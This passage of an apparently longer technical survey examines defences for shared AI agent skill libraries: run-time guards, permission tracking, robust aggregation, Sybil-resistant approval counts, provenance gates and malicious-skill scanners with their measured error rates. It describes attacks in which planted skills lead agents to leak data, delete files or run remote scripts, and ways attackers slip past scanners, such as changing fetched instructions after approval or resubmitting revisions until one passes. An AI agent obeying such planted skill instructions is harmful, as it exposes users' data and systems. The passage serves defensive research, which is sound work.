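A check at installation can't determine whether a particular use will be harmful, because the user's request, the contents of the files and the recipient of the result aren't yet known. Zheng and colleagues found direct evidence of this limit when they added a few adversarial skills to four pools of ordinary ones. The share of tasks with a policy violation rose from 35% to 58%, but Cisco's scanner, which can also look for risks across skills, gave the same number of serious alerts before and after. The final decision to allow or block an action should therefore come at run time, just before the agent sends data, makes a lasting change or runs code.

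According to *RuntimeTickets* (2026), most run-time monitors check individual tool calls. Reading a salary file and sending a message can both be normal calls, so a monitor also has to detect whether the message contains the salaries.

*ChainCaps* (2026) describes attaching to each piece of data a record of what the agent may do with it. As the data passes from tool to tool, it can lose permissions but never gain them. Suppose the agent may display or save a salary file, and may display, save or email a price list. If it combines the two in a report, the report keeps only the permissions they share, so the agent may display or save it but not email it. The messaging skill can stay installed and still send price lists.

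The method covers only explicit flows of data, in which the software can track a value as it passes from one tool to another. A language model can also read a salary and include it several steps later in text it generates. To prevent such leaks, the software would have to treat everything the model writes after opening the file as possibly containing salaries, which would block a lot of legitimate work.

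The software also needs a description of what each skill is supposed to do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that monitors will raise false alarms if they have to infer whether a transfer is legitimate, and proposes that skills declare in advance which files they read and which network addresses they contact. These declarations can also serve as permission limits.

Zheng and colleagues built a guard that combines several of these checks. Before a risky action, it looks at where the data came from, who may receive it, and whether someone authorised this action on this target. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a language model interprets the ambiguous ones. They tested it on 72 recruiting tasks with each of five models, using the pool with adversarial skills. The guard reduced the number of runs with violations from 235 of 360 to 24. In a matching set of legitimate tasks,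 agents completed 234 of 360 with the guard and 240 without it.

Violations fell by 211, but the guard may account for only part of that drop, because it correctly blocked risky actions in only 115 runs. In another 221 runs, including 70 of the 72 with Qwen3.6, the agent never took an effective risky action. The guard's presence may have changed how those agents behaved, or the runs may simply have gone differently from the earlier comparison runs. As a more cautious measure, agents attempted something risky in 139 runs, and the guard stopped 115 of them, or 83%. It did worst on data leaks, where 14 of 63 attempts got through.

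Tracking how data moves between skills would not have prevented the harmful installations in Xie and colleagues' experiment, because one skill passed only a favourable opinion to the next. To stop those installations, a guard has to require an approval stored in a record that skills can't write to, and treat a skill's statement that something is safe as untrusted text.

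## Robust aggregation applied to skills

Clipping limits how far one contributor can move an average. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a bounded number of bad contributions cannot control, even if the server doesn't know which ones are bad. The best-known rules all work on numbers, so a skill library can use them only in part.

### Three rules and one example

Suppose five clients each send a single number as an update: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The last comes from an attacker. The mean is 104 ÷ 5 = 20.8, far from any honest client's value. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03.

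Krum picks the update with the lowest score instead of blending them. An update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the number of clients, minus the number of attackers the server is set to tolerate, minus two, which gives two here. The update 0.9 is 0.1 from each of the 1.0s, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and 1.1 gets the same score. Each 1.0 is zero from the other 1.0 and 0.1 from its next neighbour, so its score is 0.01. The attacker's update is 98.9 and 99 from its nearest neighbours, so its score is about 19,582. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

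A real update contains millions of numbers. The median and trimmed mean handle each number separately, while Krum measures the distances between whole updates and returns one client's update unchanged.

| Updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 100 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100, 100 | 40.6 | 1.1 | 34.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 100, 100, 100 | 60.38 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
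| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.0 |

With two attackers, the trimmed mean fails because it drops only one value from each end. With three, the attackers are the majority and every rule fails. All these rules assume a bounded minority of Byzantine contributors, which may send anything, through fault or malice.

The last row has no attacker. The fifth client's honest update is 3.0, which could happen if the client is a hospital that treats a rare disease. The three robust rules give the same results as when the fifth update was 100. They depend on honest updates being similar to one another and have no other way to distinguish them from poisoned ones.

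### What the rules miss

Researchers proposed Krum in 2017 and applied the median and trimmed mean to federated learning a year later. By 2020, others had designed attacks that got past Krum and the median under some conditions. In the example, an attacker who sends 1.1 instead of 100 looks like an honest client. As with clipping, small shifts like this can add up over many rounds or plant a backdoor.

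*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how such attacks have developed. Some alter only the few numbers that matter most to the model, and others match honest updates in length and direction. An attacker may also behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. One common defence sorts updates into two groups and trusts the larger, but this discards honest updates when nobody is attacking and trusts the attackers when they are the majority. EnCAgg instead assumes that the server already knows at least two honest clients and uses their updates to find the honest group. A consortium of hospitals could probably name two such members, but this would be harder for a public registry with anonymous accounts.

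Recent defences for language models improve slightly on the older rules. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each client's adapter with those of several groups of clients and with its own history, then gives inconsistent adapters less weight. In the paper's tests, attackers kept their adapters close to the shared model to avoid detection. Across two text-classification datasets and two small models, the method was 0.72 to 1.21 percentage points more accurate than the best older defence in each case. It should suit a system like Fed-SE, whose agents share adapters, but the tests measured general accuracy and provide little evidence about backdoors.

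The older defences in that comparison treat similar updates in opposite ways. Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best-scoring updates, favours updates that lie close together. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates keep pointing the same way, on the assumption that one party is running them. FoolsGold was the more accurate of the two in all four cases. Similarity is also ambiguous in a skill library, where three matching contributions could come from three people who discovered the same method or from one person with three accounts.

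### Why skills have no median

A server can take the median of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 because numbers have an order, but it has no way to rank instructions to keep, archive or delete a spreadsheet. A trimmed mean also requires averaging the values, and skills cannot be averaged.

Krum needs only distances, and software can measure the distance between two texts by comparing their embeddings. A server with ten skills for the same job could pick the one closest to its neighbours. But embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. One malicious skill in the audit of 98,380 skills differed from a legitimate one by three lines, so it would lie very close to the original and the server might pick it, while passing over a sound skill that solved the problem by an unusual method.

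Some systems store skills as vectors. *P-FedSkill* (Lin, Ji and Ji, 2026) describes one called FedSkill, which groups similar skills and returns the centre of each group to the clients. A median would work there, but it doesn't help with SKILL.md files, because the centre of several embeddings is not a text that an agent can follow.

FedSkillGit, by Lan and colleagues, combines separate edits instead of whole documents. Its merging model decides whether to keep each edit, discard it as a duplicate, promote it to a shared rule or reject it as invalid. The system can usefully trace an accepted change to the original proposal, but a language model still makes the decision and nothing bounds the influence of one client.

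Robust aggregation rules work on scores, such as the success rates that FedSkillGit's clients report for each candidate skill. Suppose nine honest clients report a drop of 2 points and a dishonest tenth reports a gain of 40. A server using the mean would get +2.2 and publish the candidate, while a server using the median would get −2 and reject it. Lan and colleagues did not test FedSkillGit with dishonest clients.

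Such a rule matters more for P-FedSkill. To evaluate a skill for one client, it adds up the successes and failures that other clients report, so a client that reports more uses counts for more. If nine clients each report 2 successes in 10 uses and a tenth reports 1,000 in 1,000, the pooled success rate is 1,018 out of 1,090, or 93%, while the median of the ten clients' rates is 20%. P-FedSkill gives a client's own results more weight as they accumulate, which would correct the error, but only after the client has used the skill many times.

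Even a robust score can't catch a poisoned skill that does its job well, because honest clients will truthfully give it high marks.

### Requiring independent support

Another substitute is to count the contributors who support a skill or a particular step in it. If at most *f* contributors are dishonest, any *f* + 1 distinct supporters include at least one honest one. With two dishonest contributors, for example, three supporters are enough to guarantee that one is honest. This method works for text because it doesn't require computing a distance or an average.

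The guarantee is limited because an honest supporter can be wrong. Suppose two attackers approve a poisoned skill and ten honest reviewers also examine it, each with a 10% chance of approving it by mistake. Under a three-supporter rule, the attackers need at least one mistake, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Under a five-supporter rule, they need at least three, and the chance falls to 7%. Library operators should therefore set the threshold well above *f* + 1 if they can find enough reviewers.

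This calculation also assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all ten use the same language model and it misjudges the skill, they may all approve it. In the extreme case, where the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the chance of admitting the skill is 10% under either threshold, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce it. Reviewers who use different models would help, as would some who read the skill themselves.

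*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to shared agent memory. Each approval covers one exact text for use with one named tool, and each identity counts only once per entry. After enough recent approvals, the entry becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can skip their own check. Trust here means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness.

PerMIT also uses rejections, which a simple count of supporters ignores. In the example above, about nine of the ten honest reviewers would normally object to the poisoned skill. A single objection freezes the entry's promotion and flags it, but doesn't delete it, because an attacker could then clear out the library by objecting to everything. PerMIT then forms a panel from the next eligible users who need the entry. It removes the entry from the shared pool if enough of the panel reject it, and clears it if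 enough approve.

In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, the system promoted none of the harmful instructions that the researchers injected directly. The shared knowledge also helped new agents do significantly better on unfamiliar telecoms support tasks. Jiang, Bai and colleagues prove that the risk of promoting poisoned entries falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include a limit on how many identities the attacker can use.

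This design would help less in a skill library that changes often. Approvals apply only to the exact text reviewed, so in a system like SkillClaw an overnight edit would reset the count to zero. Popular skills might collect new approvals within hours, but others could wait for weeks.

### When one party has many accounts

Counting supporters fails if one party can easily create Sybil identities. The *f* in the rule has to include every account the attacker controls, even if only one person runs them all.

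*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and their reputations on blockchains, and finds widespread Sybil-style manipulation on all three chains it covers. A single feedback record is enough to fabricate a reputation, and it costs $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. One hundred false records would therefore cost between $0.27 and $5.50, not counting account setup. Raising the threshold from three supporters to 100 would hardly deter an attacker in such a system, but it would exclude most honest skills.

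The registry enforces only one rule against self-promotion, which bars owners from rating their own agents. An owner can get around it by funding a new wallet. One reviewer left 1,181 records for a single agent. The study recommends grouping reviewers who share a source of funds or a verified identity, then capping what each group can contribute. Skill registries could group accounts similarly, using whatever identity checks they have.

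### A gate on the evolver's evidence

Chen and colleagues built a provenance-diversity gate along these lines for systems that write skills from task records. Before an evolver may turn a repeated pattern into part of a skill, the gate applies three rules:

- At least three users must support the pattern, and they must belong to at least three clusters of related accounts.
- No single source may supply most of the support.
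- Supporting records with very similar text count against the pattern.

The first rule is the *f* + 1 rule with *f* = 2, applied to clusters as well as users. The last rule, like FoolsGold, treats close agreement as a warning sign.

Chen and colleagues tried the gate on their attack against SkillClaw, using the planted behaviour that leaks confidential data. Three of the 30 records came from the attacker, all in one cluster. Without the gate, the behaviour entered the skill in all 25 trials. The gate blocked it in all 25. It also accepted the one legitimate pattern they tested, which had support from five varied sessions.

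The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They told the gate which accounts belonged together, whereas a real operator would have to work that out. Given the correct grouping, a rule that requires three clusters will always reject a pattern from one. The 25 blocked attacks therefore confirm that the gate follows its rules, but they don't show that an operator could identify the clusters. One accepted pattern is also far too small a sample to estimate how many legitimate patterns the gate would reject. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that coordinated Sybil identities might imitate diverse support.

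The gate still uses the evidence better than a cap on each contributor's share of the pool. In the earlier trials, the attack usually worked with three planted records among 100. A 5% cap would have allowed that attack, but the gate would have blocked it if the operator had grouped the accounts correctly.

### Combining answers instead of skills

A library can also keep the skills separate and combine their outputs. Certified retrieval defences do this with documents. The language model answers a question once for each document, without seeing the others, and the system combines the answers, so one poisoned document can corrupt only one answer. The defence is "certified" because its designers can prove that the result won't change if no more than a stated number of documents are bad.

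*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with software that detects network attacks. Three clients each trained 100 decision trees, and the server pooled all 300 and took a majority vote. One client reversed 60% of its training labels. The accuracy of that client's trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the pooled accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 percentage points. The pool of trees is a union, like a registry of skills, but voting gives each tree little influence on the result.

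This was a single simulation with a rather easy task. If all 100 poisoned trees were wrong about a case, the vote would still be right if the 200 honest trees agreed on the correct answer, but it would be wrong if 51 of them made the same mistake as the poisoned trees. Voting therefore protects least on difficult cases, where honest sources already disagree.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Several organisations, called nodes, keep their documents private and score each possible answer, giving lower scores to more plausible answers. A central hub then returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, as long as no more than a declared number of nodes misbehave.

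In one example, the question is which dry material conducts electricity: copper, wood, glass or rubber. Up to two of the 16 nodes may be dishonest, so the hub considers all 137 groups of at least 14 nodes that could be the honest ones. For each group, it sets a cutoff using practice questions with known answers. It keeps an answer if at least one group's average score for that answer is no higher than that group's cutoff.

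In the example, the two dishonest nodes give 0.8 to the correct answers during practice and 0.9 to every option in the real question. The 14 honest nodes give 0 during practice, then 0 to copper and 0.1 to wood in the real question. Every node scores wood exactly 0.1 above its own practice score, so no group can support wood under its own cutoff, and the hub returns only copper. A rule that compared one group's score with another group's cutoff would wrongly keep wood, because the honest group's average for wood is 0.1 and a group that includes both dishonest nodes has a cutoff of 1.6 ÷ 14 = 0.114.

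The method can keep its guarantee and still give specific answers. With Qwen2.5-14B scoring at every node, it returned a single answer for 63% of questions in a medical test set and 83% in OpenBookQA. In simulations, preparing for six dishonest nodes instead of two added an average of only about 0.2 answers per question. However, Dubey and colleagues assume that the hub has authenticated every node, and they do not address Sybil identities.

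An agent could use skills in the same way. If a company had five skills for turning invoices into a payment file, the agent could run the task once with each and compare the five files. If one poisoned skill changed an account number, the other four files would still agree, and the agent would use their version. The company would pay for five runs instead of one, which might be reasonable for large payments but not for routine formatting.

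Voting on the files would miss harm that happens during the runs. A poisoned skill could produce a correct payment file and also send the invoices to a stranger. All five results would agree, and the invoices would already have been sent. To prevent this, the agent would have to do each run in a sandbox without network access or permission to change anything outside it, then act once on the agreed result. This suits calculations and document drafts much better than tasks whose purpose is to send, buy or delete something.

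### Agreement on shared test prompts

Testing how skills behave before releasing them avoids some of that extra work, since the comparison runs once instead of at every task. Abourayya and colleagues group clients' answers to shared public prompts, and a similar approach might work for skills. An operator could give several candidate skills the same test tasks and record which files each one changes and which addresses it contacts. A spreadsheet skill that deletes the source file when nine others keep it would stand out.

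Abourayya and colleagues designed their method for cooperation, so it would need some changes to work as a security check. If no answers form a group, their server treats them all as one group and picks the most central answer. A security check should probably reject all the candidates instead, or send them to a person. The server also compares answers by their embeddings, which might be close for two reports of the same work even if only one mentions a deleted file. Comparing recorded actions would be safer than comparing descriptions of them.

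Abourayya and colleagues used 500 test prompts in their main experiments and found that results worsened when there were very few prompts or when their format differed too much from the real task. For security, the prompts also need to expose harm that appears only under a particular trigger. If one task in 1,000 contains the trigger, 500 randomly chosen tasks have a 39% chance of including it. If the attacker can read the public prompts and choose a trigger that none of them contains, the chance is zero. FedSkillGit's private test questions are better in this respect because a contributor can't see what other clients will ask.

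Disagreement in such tests is also common among honest skills. Lin, Ji and Ji gave the same skill text to different clients in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It didn't help every client, and the best-performing text varied between clients. An operator who rejected every skill that behaved differently from the majority would lose many that suit a particular model or kind of work.

### The cost to rare skills

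All these substitutes favour knowledge that several contributors already have, but people join a shared pool largely to gain knowledge they lack. Yang and colleagues built FederatedSkill partly to cover unusual and difficult tasks, and they describe its aim as "selective absorption" rather than consensus.

In the production-planning example, only the Qwen client had found the formula. Under a rule that required two supporters, Kimi would have had to wait until another client found it independently. In the healthcare cost tasks, GLM-5 solved none of the nine on its own and two with shared skills. A client that can't solve a problem can't confirm another client's solution by finding it independently.

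Requiring independent support for each skill excludes fewer skills when the pool of contributors is larger. Suppose each contributor has a 1% chance of having learned a particular job. In a pool of 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one contributor knows it, but only an 8% chance that at least three do. In a pool of 1,000, the chance that at least three know it is above 99%. A large public registry can therefore require independent support for most skills without losing many of them, but a company with a few dozen agents would lose most of its specialised skills.

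A library also has to decide what to do when too few reviewers examine a skill. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a review process for shared agent knowledge, lists three options: accept the contribution because nobody objected, send it to arbitration, or reject it. Accepting by default is the most dangerous option for skills, because an attacker could submit a skill for a task that few others understand and wait for the review period to end. Rejecting by default removes the skills that are hardest to replace.

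PerMIT has a more useful compromise. An entry without enough approvals remains available, but each user has to confirm it before the agent may use it. For a rare skill, the checking falls to the people who need the skill, who are also the most likely to understand it. This would work poorly for agents that run overnight with nobody to ask, unless a second model did the checking.

### Honest agents that repeat a poisoned skill

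Supporters can also lack independence when all of them are honest. Once agents use a poisoned skill, their own task records will contain its harmful step. Suppose that, before the operator installs a provenance gate, an attacker adds to the library a spreadsheet skill that deletes source files. Twenty honest users then run it, and all their agents finish the task and delete the source file. The evolver now has successful records from 20 unrelated users, enough to pass a rule requiring three supporters, even though all 20 agents got the deletion step from the same skill.

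Chen and colleagues raise the possibility of this feedback loop but didn't measure it, because their experiments stopped after one round of evolution. The loop seems likely to matter in practice, since copies of harmful code sometimes outlasted the originals in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments didn't test whether an evolver would treat the copies as confirmation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

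To break the loop, Chen and colleagues suggest recording the history of each skill version and testing what agents do without the candidate skill. An operator could apply this to each step in a skill, counting a record as support only if the agent had not already been told to take that step. In the spreadsheet example, none of the 20 records would then count as support. If agents without the skill almost never deleted the source file, the operator would have good reason to remove the instruction to delete it.

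This requires the library to track which skill versions each agent loaded and which older skills those versions came from. SkillClaw already groups records by the skill the agent used, which provides part of this information. The rule would also slow honest improvements, because most of the evidence about a skill comes from the agents that follow it. A library could reduce that delay by regularly giving a few agents the same tasks without the skill, though some of that work would fail.

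## Anomaly detection and skill scanning

Anomaly detection tries to identify bad contributions and exclude them, whereas robust aggregation limits their damage without identifying them. In federated learning, anomaly detection usually means looking for updates unlike the rest. The nearest equivalent for skills is a scanner, which reads or runs each skill and flags it if it looks harmful.

### Outliers among model updates

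A server can filter out outliers by finding a centre for the round's updates, measuring each update's distance from it, and dropping those beyond a cutoff. It then averages the rest.

Suppose five clients each send an update of two numbers: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (9, 9). The median of each number is 2, so the centre is (2, 2), and the updates lie 1.4, 1, 1, 0 and 9.9 away from it. The median distance is 1. If the cutoff is three times that, the server drops the last update and averages the others to get (1.5, 1.5). The average of all five would have been (3, 3).

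An attacker who guesses the cutoff can send (4, 4) instead. That update lies only 2.8 from the centre, so the server keeps it and the average moves to (2, 2). As with robust aggregation, the attacker may still plant a backdoor with a shift this small, and the server may exclude an honest client with unusual data.

Another method, clustering, groups similar updates, often by direction rather than distance, and drops any group that looks wrong. This can catch several attackers whose similar updates would otherwise pull the centre towards them, but the server still has to determine which group to trust.

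Both methods work best when honest clients do the same job and therefore send similar updates.

### Why distance reveals little about skills

Contributors to a skill library do different jobs, so a useful skill can be an outlier. A library of programming skills could use a skill for customs forms because it covers work the other skills don't. A filter that dropped unusual contributions might have removed FederatedSkill's production-planning formula, which came from a single client.

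A harmful skill may also look ordinary. A harmful 20-word sentence makes up only 1% of a 2,000-word file, so an embedding of the file mostly reflects the other 99%.

Malicious skills can be among the most typical entries in a registry. Of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 607 (86.3%) presented malware as something the agent or user had to install first. A test for isolated points would not flag hundreds of similar skills. Comparing new uploads with known malicious skills is an easier way to catch them. *MalSkills* recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's history, of which only 100 remained after duplicates were removed. A list of known bad files could have blocked many of the other 497 if someone had already identified the first copy.

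Such a list can't detect a new attack. To catch one, a scanner has to examine the skill's instructions to the agent and what its code does.

### Four kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners are rule-based. They search a skill's files for listed patterns, such as commands that download and run a program, and report every match. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured Cisco's rule-based scanner at 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per skill, so one computer could check 100,000 skills within about eight hours. But rule-based scanners miss attacks written in unfamiliar code or ordinary prose, and they report a listed command whether or not it is appropriate for the skill's job.

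A language model can also check whether a skill's actions fit its stated purpose. It reads SKILL.md and the scripts together and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Reading a password makes sense in a skill that logs in to a web service but not in one that resizes pictures. This review is slower. In Ou and colleagues' tests, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard took 84 to 97 seconds per skill with a small model. At that rate, scanning 100,000 skills on one computer would take more than three months. The model also has to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

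Sandbox scanners run the skill in an isolated environment and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Malicious behavior seen during a run is strong evidence, but a short run can leave many triggers dormant, as the audit of 98,380 skills showed. *MalSkills* tested that audit's system, which combines a sandbox with other checks, as a stand-alone scanner, and it caught only 9 of 100 malicious skills. The test was somewhat unfair because the system was built for a survey in which people reviewed the results, but it shows that adding a sandbox doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

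Hybrid scanners combine several methods. One of them, MalSkills, is designed to detect attacks spread over several files. Suppose a troubleshooting skill's instructions call for a diagnostic report, its settings file adds the user's login details to the report, and its script uploads the result. Each file on its own could belong to a harmless skill. MalSkills first lists the sensitive operations, using 2,665 rules for code and a language model for prose. It then builds a graph linking each operation to the data it uses. In this example, the graph would show the login details reaching the upload. Finally, MalSkills compares the graph with known harmful patterns and uses a language model to judge whether the behaviour is malicious in context.

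Without that last judgement, false alarms among 100 harmless skills rose from 5 to 49, and detections among 100 malicious skills fell from 92 to 82. Detections fell to 27 when the researchers removed the code rules.

SkillLite, Ou and colleagues' hybrid, uses a small language model that can run on a company's own computers, which avoids sending private skills to an outside service. Fixed rules first collect suspicious behaviour from every file. The model reads SKILL.md and infers what the skill should need to do, then receives the evidence with its surrounding context and judges whether the behaviour fits that purpose. When the researchers removed the step of inferring the skill's purpose, the detection rate on one test set fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. There were almost no false alarms, so the model seems to have tended to judge skills safe when it had no expectations to compare them with.

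### Detection rates and false alarms

A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Neither is much use without the other. One tool that Guo and colleagues tested was originally made to detect prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a model). It flagged every malicious skill, but also all 4,000 harmless ones.

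Guo and colleagues released their benchmark, MalSkillBench, in June 2026. Besides the 703 malicious skills from public sources, it includes 27 from scanners' own test files and 3,214 that a language model wrote for the purpose. The researchers ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the intended attack. For attacks made of instructions alone, a second model judged the agent's response, and a case in which the agent noticed the attack and refused also counted. The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. The researchers tried 12 scanner configurations, including these seven:

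| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
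| VirusTotal | Many security engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most attacks also flagged many popular, harmless skills. Guo and colleagues explain that legitimate skills often install programs, run commands and request access keys, just as malicious ones do.

Most scanners detected harmful instructions less reliably than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks placed in code but 74.8% of those written as instructions, and Cisco's rules caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's full mode was the exception, catching 97.6% of the instruction attacks. The other two scanners that use language models, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's, did worst on skills that make an agent put false or biased material into its answers. Each caught only about a third of these.

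VirusTotal's result depends heavily on which malicious skills are in the test. On the 703 from public sources, its detection rate was 87.9% instead of 21.6%. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, which made up most of that set, but only 3 of the 33 that stole login details. A company that tested VirusTotal only on past campaigns could easily conclude that VirusTotal was enough.

VirusTotal's tiny false-alarm rate may be too low. All 4,000 skills counted as harmless had passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal, so the screening may have already removed harmless skills that VirusTotal would flag. Some of the other scanners' false alarms could be malicious skills that the screening missed.

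MalSkills did better than most of these scanners in its developers' own test, detecting 92% of malicious skills with a 5% false alarm rate. The test had only 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, and the malicious ones all came from previously reported attacks. The results also depended on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, MalSkills caught 70 malicious skills and raised 14 false alarms. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it caught 95 and raised 24.

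Ou and colleagues tested SkillLite and other scanners on the same three collections of skills. Every scanner in this table used the same small model. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Test set | Malicious and harmless skills | SkillLite | AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 and 4,000 | 86.9%, 5.1% | 91.1%, 23.0% | 90.7%, 46.0% |
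| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 and 1,643 | 96.1%, 5.0% | 90.2%, 23.7% | 95.0%, 43.6% |
| Skills from the audit of 98,380 | 157 and 299 | 73.7%, 4.8% | 87.3%, 16.7% | 81.5%, 26.4% |

SkillLite's false alarm rate stayed near 5% throughout, but it missed about a quarter of the audit's malicious skills, which real attackers had written. It mainly missed skills whose risky behaviour seemed to fit their stated purpose. Its score on SkillTrustBench may be too favourable, because the evaluation left out 1,014 skills that the benchmark labels as suspicious, and these could well be the hardest to judge.

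AI-Infra-Guard's false-alarm rate on MalSkillBench was 23.0% here and 15.5% in Guo and colleagues' test, where it used a different model. A registry that changes the model behind its scanner should therefore remeasure its error rates.

### When most alarms are false

A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. How often its alarms are right depends on the base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious. Suppose an operator runs this scanner on the two collections from the registry audits, and that the audits found every malicious skill.

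| | Academic audit | Koi's first ClawHub audit |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills | 157 | 341 |
| Malicious skills flagged (95%) | 149 | 324 |
| Harmless skills flagged (5%) | 4,911 | 126 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | about 3% | about 72% |

In the academic collection, harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by more than 600 to 1, so even 5% of the harmless ones is a large number. At ten minutes per skill, a person would need about 21 working weeks to check the 5,060 flagged skills. Automatically banning flagged skills would remove 33 harmless ones for each malicious one.

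A second scanner with the same error rates could reduce the work. If the operator acted only when both scanners flagged a skill, and their errors were independent, about 142 malicious and 246 harmless skills would remain, so 37% of the alarms would be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, since scanners tend to wrongly flag the same legitimate skills, such as those that install other programs.

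The registry search in *MalSkills* covered 150,108 skills. Reviewers confirmed 65% of the alarms, compared with 95% in the balanced test. They confirmed 230 of 252 alarms (91%) on the ClawHub registry but only 25 of 97 (26%) on Skills Directory.

Still, 65% is far better than a 5% false-alarm rate would allow. At that rate, MalSkills would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills, but reviewers rejected only 220 of its alarms. Unless it missed a very large number of malicious skills, its false-alarm rate in the registries was about 0.15%. This rate may be lower than in the balanced test because the harmless skills in that test were popular, and popular skills may do more things that look risky. At 0.15%, the scanner in the worked example would raise about 147 false alarms in the academic collection, and half of its alarms would be right. A large registry needs a false-alarm rate closer to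 this level for people to be able to review every alarm.

### Skills that agents write themselves

Wu and colleagues tested four common detectors on the eight skills they had planted among 232 ordinary ones, and on the infected skills that agents wrote after reading the planted skills.

A prompt injection detector caught all eight planted skills, but it also flagged about 109 ordinary ones (47%), so only 7% of its alarms were correct. A general safety classifier caught two of the eight. A code scanner caught all eight and flagged 8% of the ordinary skills, but it caught only two after a small change to the planted code.

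The detectors mostly did worse on the agents' own infected skills. The prompt-injection detector caught 11% of them and the safety classifier 2%. The code scanner caught 85%, but only 7% after the same small change. A blocklist that already contained the planted skills' names caught none of 275.

Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters whose only inputs are the skills attackers submitted and which of those skills agents call by name. Once the library has admitted a planted skill and an agent has retrieved it, such a filter cannot change the chance that the agent copies it. The filter doesn't check the agent's new skill, and it doesn't change what the agent reads or how the agent writes. It can reduce copying only by keeping planted skills out of the library.

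The result follows almost directly from the filter's definition, but it matters in practice. A filter that blocked seven of the eight planted skills would detect 87.5% of them, but judging by DeepSeek's results with a single planted skill, it might only halve the copying. A library also has to scan the skills its own agents and evolver write, using a detector that works on them.

### Content that changes after approval

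In June 2026, the security company AIR published a test in which a skill passed every scanner it tried and changed its behaviour afterwards. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill's stated purpose was to build web pages with a Google design tool. The skill contained no harmful code but sent the agent to an outside website, which AIR controlled, for setup instructions. At first, the link led to the tool's real documentation. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR.

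The scanners, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those connected to the registry skills.sh, had examined only the files in the skill. Those files never changed, so a second scan would have found nothing new, and pinning the skill to the approved version would not have protected users. In the Paperclip attack, by contrast, the attacker altered the skills themselves, so a new scan could have caught the change.

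AIR also made its skill look reputable by submitting it to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects to show approval. The maintainers accepted the skill within days, and it then appeared under a well-known name with a clean scan result.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and AIR had a commercial interest because it published the test while launching its own marketplace of vetted skills. The reach is therefore uncertain, but the weakness is well established. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch outside content, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

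Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It pointed out that an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes. If a scanner has a 95% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, an attacker who submits 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better. A registry could make this harder by limiting repeated submissions and reviewing accounts with many rejections, but attackers can test their skills privately on an open-source scanner without the registry seeing the failed attempts.

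A registry could close the gap that AIR used by requiring skills to include their setup instructions, so that the scanner and the agent read the same text. If a skill has to fetch outside content, the agent's software could compare that content with the approved copy before using it. Both rules would inconvenience honest contributors whose skills depend on frequently updated documentation.

### What registries and vendors scan

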